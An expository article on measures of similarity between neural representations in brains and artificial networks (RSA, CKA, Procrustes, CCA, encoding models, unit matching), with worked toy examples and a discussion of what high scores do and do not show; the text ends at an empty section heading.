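# What similarity between neural representations does and does not show: geometry, axes, descent, meaning and brain-scores

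## How the representations of two systems are compared

A neural network, whether in a brain or in software, responds to an input with a pattern of activity across its units, which researchers call a representation of that input. A brain's units are nerve cells, or small patches of tissue that a scanner measures together, while a software network's units are simple numerical elements arranged in layers. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers compare representations between a network trained to recognise objects and a monkey's visual cortex, between two networks, and between two people or species. They often find that both systems organise the same inputs in similar ways. The meaning of this finding depends on the measure used, because different measures have different criteria for similarity.

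One layer of an image network can have thousands of units, while the monkey recordings used in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) come from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that supports object recognition. No list matches the units to the sites, and such a list may not be possible. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) states that without shared coordinates there is nothing to correlate. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) describes the lack of a match as a problem of correspondence, and points out that it also arises between two people, two species, or two ways of recording from one brain.

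### The table of inputs by units

To compare two systems, a researcher shows both the same $n$ inputs, such as images, sounds or sentences, and records each system's responses in a table with one row per input and one column per unit. The first table, $X$, has $n$ rows and $p$ columns, and the second, $Y$, has $n$ rows and $q$ columns. Row 7 of each table holds the responses to the same input, but the columns of $X$ and $Y$ have no known relation.

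With brain data, each row is usually an average, because a cell's response varies from one presentation to the next. Kostousov and colleagues' data cover 3,200 images, with each response averaged over 50 presentations. Before comparing the tables, most researchers subtract each column's mean, a step called centring, so that a unit's resting level does not affect the result.

A toy case with four inputs and two units per system can be checked by hand. System B is system A rotated by about 37 degrees. The response of B's first unit is 0.8 times that of A's first unit minus 0.6 times that of A's second, and the response of B's second unit is 0.6 times that of A's first plus 0.8 times that of A's second.

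| Input | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | −2.4 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

The two systems look different when compared column by column. A's first unit gives the same response to inputs 1 and 3, and neither of B's units does. But if each row is plotted as a point on a plane, the rows of A form a rectangle three wide and four high, and the rows of B form the same rectangle, tilted.

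### Comparing tables of distances or inner products

*Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) sorts most measures into two families. One family fits an explicit map from the units of one system to the units of the other. The other compares the inputs with each other inside each system, then compares the results across the systems, so it doesn't need to map units.

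Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced, belongs to the family that avoids the units. The researcher computes the distance between every pair of rows in $X$, does the same in $Y$, and correlates the two lists of distances:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho\big(D_X,\,D_Y\big),\qquad (D_X)_{ij}=\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$$

Here $x_i$ is the row for input $i$, and $\rho$ is usually Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the distances. Four inputs make six pairs.

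| Pair of inputs | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Distance in B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The lists are identical, so RSA gives 1, its highest value. Rotating a set of points, reflecting them, shifting them all together or relabelling the units never changes the distances between them. Enlarging the whole figure multiplies every distance by the same factor, which does not change the correlation. The pattern of distances that stays the same under all these changes is called the representational geometry. A change that, by design, does not affect a measure is called an invariance of that measure.

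Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) stress in their survey of similarity measures, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that the invariances of RSA depend on the distance the researcher chooses. RSA is invariant to rotation when the distance is Euclidean, but generally not when it is one minus the correlation between two rows, another common choice. The correlation formula subtracts each row's average over the units, and a rotation changes that average.

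In a third system, C, the first unit responds twice as strongly as A's and the second is unchanged. The rectangle is now six wide and four high, and the distances are 6, 4, 7.2, 7.2, 4 and 6. The sides have changed places in the ranking, so RSA between A and C falls to 0.5.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) replaces distances with inner products: multiply two rows unit by unit and add up the results. The inner products of all pairs of rows form the table $XX^\top$, and CKA measures the agreement between $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. In the common linear version, for centred tables,

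$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Linear CKA is unaffected by rotation, reflection, shifts and uniform scaling. Between A and B it is 1. Between A and C it is about 0.80, so it registers the stretch too, though less sharply than RSA does.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), who introduced CKA as a way to compare the representations of neural networks, argued in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a measure should register a stretch. A later layer can undo any invertible linear change in an earlier one, including a stretch, but training by gradient descent is sensitive to such changes. Networks trained from different random starting points also tend to agree on their directions of largest variance, so the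 amount of variance along a direction carries information that a measure should keep.

### Fitting a map between the units

The second family of methods fits a transformation from one system's table to the other's. Depending on the method, the transformation can be as strict as a one-to-one pairing of single units or as loose as any linear formula.

Procrustes analysis allows only rotations and reflections. It finds the one that brings the two sets of points closest together and reports the distance that remains:

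$$P(X,Y)=\min_{R}\ \lVert X-YR\rVert_F,\qquad R^\top R=I$$

If one system has fewer units, the researcher pads its table with columns of zeros. The distance between A and B is 0, because a rotation undoes the tilt exactly. The distance between A and C is 3, because no rotation turns one rectangle into the other. Centring removes shifts, but uniform scaling still affects the distance unless the researcher first rescales both tables to the same overall size.

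Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives each system its own set of weights. It looks for the weighted sum of $X$'s units and the weighted sum of $Y$'s units that correlate most strongly over the inputs, then for the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on:

$$\rho_i=\max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\;Yv_i),\qquad R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2\quad (p\le q)$$

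Because the weights can take any value, the score stays the same under any invertible linear change to either system, including unequal stretching and shearing. A scores 1 with both B and C.

Kornblith and colleagues proved that no measure with this invariance can distinguish between representations that have at least as many independent units as there are inputs. In the toy case, if A had a third unit whose responses were not a combination of the first two and a constant, its three centred columns could reproduce any centred pattern over the four inputs, and CCA would report a perfect match with any other system. Real layers often have more units than an experiment has images, so users of CCA commonly discard the low-variance directions first.

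A linear encoding model, the standard tool for comparing networks with brains, fits weights in one direction only. It predicts each brain response as a weighted sum of the network's activations:

$$\hat W=\arg\min_W\ \lVert Y-XW\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which keeps a model with thousands of predictors from memorising the data, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) uses a typical procedure. It divides the images into five parts, tries ten values of $\lambda$ between 1 and 100 million, fits the weights on some images, and correlates predicted with measured responses on the images left out. It then averages the correlations over the splits. Many researchers also divide the result by a noise ceiling, an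 estimate of the best score possible given the noise in the recordings.

Without the penalty, any invertible linear change to the predicting system $X$ leaves this score unchanged. With the penalty, rotating $X$ still has no effect, but stretching some directions more than others can change the score, because the model can use directions with larger responses while keeping its weights, and so the penalty, smaller. If the researcher pools the explained variance over all of $Y$'s units, rotating $Y$ doesn't change the total, but stretching one of its units makes that unit count for more.

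An encoding score measures the network together with the fitted weights, which are not part of the network. *Beyond linear regression* (2022) distinguishes a model of brain function, which is meant to mimic the brain's computations and is not trained on neural data, from a mapping model, which links features to a neural measurement.

A more flexible map makes high scores easier to reach and therefore less informative. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 35 vision models trained on the same image collection but with different architectures and training methods. For each measure, it compared the average score for pairs of models within a family with the average for pairs across families, and expressed the gap in standard deviations. The gap was 3.95 for RSA, 3.91 for linear CKA, and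 smaller for unconstrained linear prediction. But separating families is only one use of a measure, and a researcher who asks whether a network contains the information needed to reconstruct a brain response has good reason to use a flexible map.

### One direction or two

The result of a regression also depends on which system is used to predict the other. Suppose system D consists of A's first unit alone, which responds 0, 3, 0, 3 to the four inputs. Regression from A to D is perfect, with a weight of one on A's first unit and zero on its second. Regression from D to A recovers A's first unit but nothing of its second, so it explains 36% of A's total variance. Because the two figures differ, neither can be called the similarity of A and D. Linear CKA gives 0.49 whichever system comes first.

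The table gives the scores of A against the other three. RSA uses Euclidean distance and Spearman's correlation, CCA uses the mean squared canonical correlation, and the regressions use no penalty and no held-out inputs.

| Measure | B (A rotated) | C (one unit doubled) | D (one unit missing) | Symmetric? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.80 | 0.49 | yes |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | 0 | 3 | 4 | yes |
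| CCA | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Variance explained, from A to the other | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Variance explained, from the other to A | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | no |

In *Mind over metrics* (The Transmitter, 2026), Alex Williams, a computational neuroscientist at New York University and the Flatiron Institute, distinguishes what regression shows from what geometric measures show. A good regression score means that a researcher can recover the second system's activity from the first's, while a good score on a geometric measure means that both systems arrange their responses to the inputs similarly. Williams thinks neither framing is wrong, but he warns against treating an answer to one question as an answer to the other. On his account, Procrustes distance has the further advantage of obeying the triangle inequality, so two systems that are both close to a third cannot be far apart, and a researcher can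 place many systems on one consistent map.

Muzellec and Kar (2025) found this asymmetry in real data. In *Reverse Predictivity*, they used regression in the usual direction, to predict the responses of cells in macaque inferior temporal cortex from network units, and then in reverse, to predict the units from the cells. The images were 1,320 natural or naturalistic pictures of ten kinds of object, plus 300 in altered styles such as outlines and drawings (York University, *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence*, 2026). Networks that explained about half of the variance in the cells' responses often contained many units that could not be predicted from the cells. Prediction between one monkey and another worked about equally well in both directions. This is evidence against the explanation that the asymmetry arises only because a recording samples few of the cells in an area.

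Such results support running the regression in both directions. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) also recommends this, but for a different reason, because researchers can map responses between any two animals in either direction, and a model that is to pass for a typical animal should meet the same test.

A reverse score also needs careful interpretation. Kostousov and colleagues trained an image network with a penalty that controlled how quickly its variance fell off from the largest direction to the smaller ones. With the steepest fall-off, the share of the network's variance that the monkey recordings explained rose from 12% to 29%, while the forward score dropped somewhat. The steeper networks also spread their activity over fewer effective dimensions. System D is easy to predict partly because there is little to predict, and some of the gain here may likewise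 reflect a simpler target rather than a more brain-like one.

### How the measures are related

Klabunde and colleagues counted more than thirty similarity measures in use, but several of them are close relatives. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, proved that RSA turns into linear CKA under three conditions: the researcher uses squared Euclidean distances, centres the distance table so that its rows and columns sum to zero, and compares the two tables by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them when each is read as one long list of numbers. In symbols, with $S$ for cosine similarity, $C$ for the centring step, $D$ for the squared distances and $K$ for the inner products,

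$$S(CD_XC,\;CD_YC)=S(CK_XC,\;CK_YC)$$

Systems A and D show how much these settings matter. With ordinary distances and Spearman's correlation, their RSA score is 0. With squared distances and cosine similarity but no centring, it is 0.78. Adding centring lowers it to 0.49, exactly the CKA value. Williams gives an example with three inputs in two dimensions where the CKA between two systems is 0, its minimum, but uncentred RSA is about one third, the lowest value possible for any three points in the plane. An RSA score is therefore hard to interpret without the distance, correlation and centring used to compute it.

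Kornblith and colleagues showed that linear CKA works like CCA but weights each direction by the variance it explains. Doubling one unit's activations in one of two identical representations therefore lowers their CKA score but leaves their CCA score at 1.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) connects these scores to what another part of a system could read out. Suppose a researcher uses a weighted sum of units to recover some quantity $z$, with one value per input, from the activity in $X$, and does the same from $Y$. If only large weights are penalised, the best readout from $X$ is proportional to $XX^\top z$. Harvey and colleagues let $z$ vary at random, with no relation between its values for different inputs, and averaged the agreement between the two readouts. After normalisation, that average is linear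 CKA. If the strength of the output is penalised instead of the weights, the same calculation gives the CCA score for systems of equal size.

Procrustes distance is stricter. When it is small, the readouts from suitably normalised tables must be close on average. But if two systems differ a little in many dimensions at once, their readouts can be close on average even though the Procrustes distance is large. These results give the geometric scores a limited functional meaning, because they concern what a linear readout could extract, averaged over every possible target, and most of those targets may be of no use to either system.

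All of these formulas start from a finished table, so a score depends on the inputs chosen for its rows as well as on the two systems, and no formula can correct for a poor choice. Khaous and Wisniewski measured how much that choice matters in speech, where the acoustic arrangement of vowels supplies an independent standard. They compared 27 representations across fifteen languages to see how much more closely trained speech and audio models match that arrangement than simple spectral features do. The trained models' advantage was 0.0545 on the RSA scale. Swapping some vowel categories for others, with their number fixed, changed the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average. Using more or fewer categories hardly mattered.

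If a network and a brain area score highly on well-chosen inputs, the researcher has established a correspondence, a reproducible statistical relation between two tables. This does not by itself show that the two systems use the same axes, so that single units match; that they share an origin, which for a biologist would mean descent from a common ancestor; that the matched patterns mean the same thing; or that the same mechanism produces them. If the measured similarity was geometric and no one fitted a prediction, it also does not show that the network would get a high brain-score, a grade for how well its activations predict brain recordings.

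## What a high similarity score leaves open

Researchers who find a high score often go on to conclude that the two systems represent the same features of the world. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, one of the inventors of RSA, wrote in a 2015 review that object-recognition networks learn representations "highly similar" to those in the inferior temporal cortex of humans and monkeys. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues quote this passage in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022). They grant that many authors use such phrases as shorthand for similar geometry, but think readers still tend to infer that the systems work alike.

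Written out, the inference needs four premises:

1. The score is high compared with what the two systems would reach without shared features.
2. Two systems agree this well about the distances between inputs only if they respond to the same features of those inputs.
3. The agreement extends to the information each system uses for its task, and is not limited to the largest differences in activity.
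4. Another reasonable choice of inputs would have given a similar score.

Each premise can fail, and researchers have built or found cases where it does.

### Different features, the same distances

Dujmović and colleagues start with two systems whose formulas they know. Each input is a point on a plane, which stands for an object with two measurable features. In one system, the similarity of two objects depends on the straight-line distance between their points, while in the other it depends only on the angle between those points as seen from the origin.

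Suppose that one class of objects lies around the point (1, 8) and another around (8, 1). The centres are 9.9 units apart and their directions differ by 76 degrees, so both systems separate the classes and their tables correlate strongly. If the centres are at (1, 1) and (8, 8) instead, they are still 9.9 units apart, but the angle between them is zero. The first system, which uses distance, still separates the classes, but the second can't because it uses angle, so the correlation is low. Neither system has changed, so the high score came from a set of inputs in which distance and angle happened to be correlated.

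Dujmović and colleagues call features of this kind second-order confounds. They can be quite different from each other but still arrange the inputs in the same pattern of distances. Suppose a set of photographs shows balloons and light bulbs, which are both glossy and round, and dogs, which are neither. A system that responds only to gloss and a system that responds only to shape could have nearly the same geometry for these photographs.

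The researchers tested this with image networks by adding a confound to the training images. They trained one network on ordinary photographs in ten categories, and others on the same photographs with one pixel altered in each, whose position indicated the category. The other networks learned to rely on the pixel alone, classifying the altered images perfectly but doing little better than chance on the originals. In one version, the researchers chose the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them correlated above 0.9 with the ordinary network's distances between categories. They then repeated the experiment with brain recordings in place of the ordinary network.

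| Compared with | Images | Planted cue | How the researchers placed the cue | RSA of the network that used the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinarily trained network | 10 categories | One pixel | To match that network's category distances | Close to the score between two ordinary networks |
| Inferior temporal cortex of two macaques | 3,200 images, 8 categories | A patch of 5 by 5 pixels | To match the monkeys' category distances | Equal to an ordinary network's score |
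| Human inferior temporal cortex | 910 images, 6 categories | One pixel | Closer together for related categories | Equal to an ordinary network's score |

In every case, the score fell when the cue's positions did not follow the pattern. In the first two experiments, it was also low when the researchers showed the networks images without the cue. The cue-trained networks compared with brains started from random weights, so earlier training on natural images could not explain the match.

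The human case is the most worrying for ordinary practice, because the researchers placed the pixels according to the category tree of the image set, without using the brain data. They put the pixels for animate things near each other and those for faces nearer still. Colour, texture or any other feature whose values follow such a tree could have the same effect.

These experiments show that a close match in distances does not require shared features, but they do not show how often published matches arise this way. The researchers planted the cues, which were absent from the images the monkeys and people had seen. Dujmović and colleagues say their results cannot show whether such confounds account for existing findings. A workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, argues that the image sets in use probably contain such confounds.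 The category-tree experiment makes that plausible, but someone would still have to find one in a real image set and show that it drives the score.

### High scores without the task information

The geometries of two systems can also match closely while one lacks information that the other needs. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, using recordings from five experiments on monkeys. For each experiment, they filled a table the same size as the recorded data with random numbers, then used an algorithm to adjust the numbers gradually until the table's similarity to the recordings was close to 1. During this process, they trained simple classifiers to read the experiment's variables from the table, such as which of eight directions the animal reached in, or whether it had to attend to the colour or the motion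 of some dots.

With recordings from the frontal eye field, which helps control gaze, CKA and unpenalised regression scores approached 1 while the classifiers still did worse than on the real recordings. Penalised regression with held-out conditions had the same problem at some penalty strengths.

What counts as a good score depends on both the measure and the dataset. Cloos and colleagues also noted the score at which a classifier's accuracy had risen 90% of the way from chance to its accuracy on the real data. For recordings from the prefrontal cortex, that score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. On a version of Procrustes distance rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match, it was about 0.5 for the prefrontal data but more than 0.8 for the frontal eye field data.

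The cause lies partly in how the measures weight variance. Activity can be split into uncorrelated directions, called principal components, with variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2$ and so on. Suppose a researcher replaces the activity along direction $k$ with noise of equal variance and compares the altered table $\tilde X_k$ with the original. Cloos and colleagues derived that

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,\tilde X_k)\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

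Suppose a representation has two directions, with 90% and 10% of the variance, and noise replaces the smaller one. CKA between the original and altered representations is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. The rescaled Procrustes score, which does not square the variances, is about 0.71. If the smaller direction held the instruction to attend to colour or motion, the altered system would lose that instruction completely but still have a nearly perfect CKA.

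An algorithm that searches for high scores can find tables that no trained network would produce, so its results are evidence of what can happen at a high score, but weak evidence of what usually happens. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) examined the usual case by comparing 19 vision models in pairs and testing whether models with similar representations also classified images similarly, mistakes included. Procrustes distance and linear CKA tracked this behaviour best and clearly separated trained from untrained networks, while linear prediction tracked it only moderately. Among real vision models, a higher geometric score is therefore some evidence of similar behaviour, though weaker evidence when the behaviour depends on a direction with little variance.

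### How the choice of inputs sets the answer

Khaous and Wisniewski's vowel experiments use the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, as the independent standard. The two formant frequencies give each vowel a position on an acoustic plane, and ordinary signal processing can extract them from a recording without using any of the models under test.

They tested the effect of swapping vowels in English, which has 28 vowel categories in their data. They drew 500 random sets of five vowels and computed how far a trained speech model outscored simple spectral features on each set. The swing between sets was more than two and a half times the advantage they were measuring, and on some sets the spectral features scored higher. Restricting the draws to sets as spread out over the vowel plane as the vowels of real languages removed only about a fifth of the variation.

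The problem shrinks as the sets grow. The standard deviation of the advantage fell from 0.144 with five categories to 0.047 with twelve and 0.023 with twenty, partly because any two sets of twenty drawn from 28 share most of their members. But small sets are common in practice. In the same data, Spanish has five vowel categories and Mandarin has seven.

Rankings of models were more stable than the size of the gaps between models. The rankings of all 27 representations on two random sets of fourteen English vowels correlated at 0.93. The correlation was only 0.31 with five vowels and without the untrained networks and other controls. Rankings of languages by how well the models captured their vowels were much less stable.

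Scores depend on how the categories are grouped as well as on selection. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English categories into 12, the scores of the six weakest representations rose by 0.12 on average and those of the six strongest by 0.03.

Other kinds of input show similar effects. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compared how three models that process images and text arrange six emotions. CKA between models given the same source of examples was at least 0.94, but CKA between different sources within the same model fell as low as 0.69. One image collection was a clear outlier, with a median within-model RSA of 0.04 with the other sources, compared with 0.75 among those others. Six emotions give only fifteen pairwise distances, so a few unusual ones can change the result a lot. Ciernik, Linhardt and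 colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, warn more generally that two models' similarity on one dataset may not carry over to another.

### What untrained networks score

RSA has no natural unit, so a score of 0.87 can't be judged high on its own. Khaous and Wisniewski therefore built a scale from cases that are easy to interpret. Each figure is a median over fifteen languages.

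| Representation compared with the acoustic plane | RSA |
|---|---|
| The plane itself | 0.99997 |
| Trained speech and audio models | 0.90 |
| Spectral features, with no learning | 0.85 |
| Speech networks with random weights | 0.50 |
| A network trained on photographs, given pictures of the sound | 0.33 |

The untrained networks have the same layers as the trained speech models and still score 0.50. On a scale where 0.50 is 0% and an exact match is 100%, the trained models score 80% and the spectral features 71%. Most of the trained models' 0.90 therefore does not depend on training a network on speech, which adds only about nine points on this scale.

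An untrained network can score well because very similar inputs usually produce similar activity, even when the weights are random. The layout of the layers also adds structure. In an image network, for instance, each unit in the early layers responds to a small patch of the picture. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) found that an untrained network matched the geometry of a macaque's primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, better than any of the trained networks they compared it with. In higher visual areas, training made a clear difference.

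Raw inputs are also a useful baseline. Khaous and Wisniewski ran a version of their test on computer-drawn shapes, where the correct geometry is known exactly. They used the layer at the same relative depth in each network, so that networks with many layers could not benefit from choosing the best one. Plain pixels scored 0.69, and the best of three trained vision models scored 0.61.

An untrained copy is also the same size as the trained network, which matters because researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, found signs that width and depth alone can inflate CKA. But this baseline only measures what training adds. The networks that learned to use a single pixel would easily score higher than their untrained copies, because they learned the geometry they share with the brain.

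### Dogs, cars and eight categories

Much of what image networks learn in common may be coarse. *Dogs aren’t Cars* (2026) argues that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual images. When an image set spans many categories, any competent classifier places the dogs far from the cars, and this shared division dominates the score.

In a small example, two systems with two units each receive eight pictures, four of dogs and four of cars. In both systems, the first unit responds with 3 to every dog and −3 to every car. The second unit responds with 1 or −1, depending in one system on whether the object faces left or right, and in the other on whether the background is light or dark. Within each category, every combination of direction and background occurs once. Over all eight pictures, CKA is 81/82, or 0.99. Over the four dogs alone, the first unit's response is constant,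 so centring removes it, and CKA is 0.

*Dogs aren't Cars* draws on two winning entries in a contest at a 2026 machine-learning conference. One track, described in Re-Align Workshop's *The Re-Align Hackathon* (2026), asked for the 1,000 images on which a large pool of vision models would agree least, as measured by CKA. The winning entry, described in Re-Align Workshop's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, started with 6,250 pictures of 118 dog breeds and seven wild relatives, and used 25 models to search for the pictures on which those models agreed least. Across the full pool of about 141 models, the average CKA between two models on the selected pictures was 0.45.

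The search selected for disagreement, so that figure is probably lower than an ordinary set of dog pictures would give. Restricting the images to dogs also left some category structure in place, contrary to what *Dogs aren't Cars* suggests. The images come from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories that treats each breed as a separate category, and networks trained on it learn to tell the breeds apart. The entry is good evidence that agreement on mixed images can hide disagreement on a narrower set, but it does not measure how much of a typical score comes from categories.

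In the other track, entrants had to find the 20 models that agree most. Small convolutional networks won, with an average CKA of 0.76, against 0.56 for the contest's baseline. Re-Align Workshop's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* suggests that small networks end up alike because they have little room for anything the task doesn't require. This is a conjecture, since the entrants picked models by their scores and did not vary size alone.

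Mehta and Bonner studied coarseness by changing what networks were trained to do. They took an existing network's responses to the ImageNet pictures, found the direction of greatest variance, and split the pictures in half at the median along it. Splitting along a second direction made four groups, and a third made eight. They then trained new networks from scratch to sort pictures into these groups, and compared them with networks of the same design trained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

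With as few as eight groups, the new networks matched or exceeded the RSA scores of the 1,000-category networks for both the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques and higher visual areas in eight people. The kind of grouping mattered, since networks trained on groups derived from raw pixel values scored below an untrained network.

Mehta and Bonner conclude that a coarse learning signal is enough to produce brain-like representations. But RSA on a broad mixture of pictures may instead mostly reflect broad divisions, so that learning finer ones does little to raise a network's score. Some of their checks count against this explanation. Encoding models, which reweight the network's features to predict each brain response, gave similar results, and keeping only the leading directions of the 1,000-category network did not reproduce the scores of the networks trained with the coarse signal.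 Those coarsely trained networks also agreed best with human judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out, but the judgements compared objects from different categories, so they too favour broad divisions. Repeating the comparison within a single category, such as dogs, would help decide between the two explanations. Until then, a high score with visual cortex is weak evidence that a network makes the brain's finer distinctions.

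### How far better stimuli and more measures help

A defender of these measures can reply that most of the failures come from the inputs, and Dujmović and colleagues largely agree. They criticize the inferences people draw from RSA. They recommend using RSA to compare a brain's distance table with one built from an explicit hypothesis, for example that only the brightness of an image matters.

They also recommend using images that separate confounded features. If glossy objects in a set of photographs also tend to be round, a researcher can add matte balloons and glossy boxes and see whether the match holds. This kind of test worked in their own experiments, where removing the planted pixel exposed the networks that depended on it. Another option is to use images designed to make two models' predictions differ, so that the brain's response can be closer to one than the other.

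Such tests cover only the features that someone has thought to vary. A natural photograph has a vast number of features, and Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that removes confounds nobody has identified. Testing on held-out images does not help if the confound is present throughout the collection. Khaous and Wisniewski ask researchers to report every category they used, because simple summaries of an input set are not enough. In the vowel data, four statistics describing how a set covered the acoustic plane explained only about a tenth of the variation in the result.

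Some defenders instead hold that a system's representation is its geometry, so two systems with matching distances represent the inputs alike by definition. On this view, a confound cannot make a match false. But the match still holds only for the inputs tested. The two formulas at the start of this section would represent the world alike for one set of objects and differently for another.

In the results of Cloos and colleagues, the formulas, rather than poor stimuli, cause the loss of small but important directions. A second measure helps with this problem, since a high Procrustes score rules out much of what a high CKA score permits. Researchers can also change the data before computing the score. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, removes the leading principal components before RSA to test whether a few dominant directions account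 for the result. It also includes networks with random weights as a reference.

However, agreement between measures is weaker evidence than it seems. In the vowel study, RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 representations almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Without the untrained networks and other controls, the correlations fell to 0.78 to 0.91, so part of the agreement came from the easily detected difference between trained and untrained systems. Cloos and colleagues found that in one of the monkey datasets a high Procrustes score guarantees a high CKA score, so reporting both does not provide two independent pieces of evidence.

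*Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compares brain responses to scenes across people and with vision and language models. Changing the type of correlation used in RSA left the strength of the match across brain regions almost the same, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two versions, and CKA preserved the main division into two pathways. The finding is therefore unlikely to depend on one formula, but these checks cannot rule out a confound in the scenes, because every measure starts from responses to the same pictures.

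In *Why “Convergent Evidence” and “Representational Similarity Analysis” Fail as Methodological Principles*, Ramirez (2026) rejects appeals to agreement between methods altogether. He argues that recording and preprocessing affect brain data so strongly that similar RSA results can support incompatible conclusions about the neural code. He thinks researchers need an explicit model of how a proposed representation, the noise and the measuring process together produce the data. That is reasonable when the data being compared come from different instruments, but agreement between methods can still be useful evidence. If several measures agree, and the match also holds for images that separate gloss from shape, then gloss is no longer a good explanation for the match. This gives real support to the claim that both systems respond to shape, though they may compute it in different ways.

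## Same geometry, different axes: when units match one to one

Even if a network and a monkey's visual cortex arrange a set of well-chosen images in the same way, and the match survives every check for confounds, the monkey may have no cell that does the job of a particular unit in the network. This is because a rotation can change what every unit responds to without changing any distance between the images. Looking for such a cell makes sense only if the individual units of the two systems match one to one, a claim called coordinate identity.

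### Linear maps, rotations and reorderings

Let $X$ and $Y$ be centred tables for two systems with the same number of units. The less drastic the change needed to turn one table into the other, the more the systems have in common.

| Change that turns $Y$ into $X$ | What the systems then share | Measures that ignore this change |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | Whatever a weighted sum of units can extract | CCA, unpenalised regression |
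| A rotation or reflection | All distances between inputs | RSA with Euclidean distances, linear CKA, Procrustes distance |
| A reordering of the units | The responses of each single unit | One-to-one matching |

Every reordering is a rotation or reflection, and every rotation or reflection is a linear map, so a match in one row guarantees a match in the rows above it, but not in the rows below. For example, a linear map can turn A into system C, which has one of A's units doubled, but a rotation or reflection cannot.

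Rotating A by 45 degrees gives a new system, E, whose units are not just A's units reordered. E's first unit is A's first unit minus A's second, and E's second unit is their sum, with both divided by $\sqrt2$.

| Input | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | E, unit 1 | E, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | −2.83 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | −0.71 | 4.95 |

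The six distances are the same as before, so RSA is 1. But each of E's units correlates at 0.6 with A's first unit and, ignoring the sign, at 0.8 with A's second. (A's two units are uncorrelated and their standard deviations are in the ratio 3 to 4. On that scale, their sum or difference has a standard deviation of 5, which gives 3/5 and 4/5.) The best one-to-one pairing therefore reaches an average correlation of 0.7, although no unit in E does what a unit in A does.

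Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, measure this kind of difference by taking the Procrustes formula and allowing only reorderings:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{P}\ \lVert X-YP\rVert_F,\qquad P\ \text{a reordering of the units}$$

Between A and E this distance is 3.8, while the Procrustes distance is 0.

The formula needs systems of equal size, which a network and a set of recorded cells almost never are. One solution is to match each unit to the unit it correlates with most in the other system, even if that unit already has a match. Researchers call this semi-matching. It favours large networks, because a large enough collection of units contains a good match for almost any unit. Khosla and Williams give an example in which a six-unit network perfectly matches each of two three-unit networks that have nothing in common with each other.

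Their alternative, soft matching, makes every unit count. Each of $X$'s $p$ units has a share of $1/p$ to distribute among $Y$'s units, and each of $Y$'s $q$ units must receive exactly $1/q$:

$$s(X,Y)=\max_{P\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\mathrm{corr}(x_i,y_j),\qquad \sum_j P_{ij}=\tfrac1p,\quad \sum_i P_{ij}=\tfrac1q$$

System D consists only of A's first unit. Semi-matching from D to A gives 1, because D's only unit is identical to A's first. Soft matching gives 0.5 in both directions, because half of the weight must go to A's second unit, which D lacks.

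### Rotating a system to test its axes

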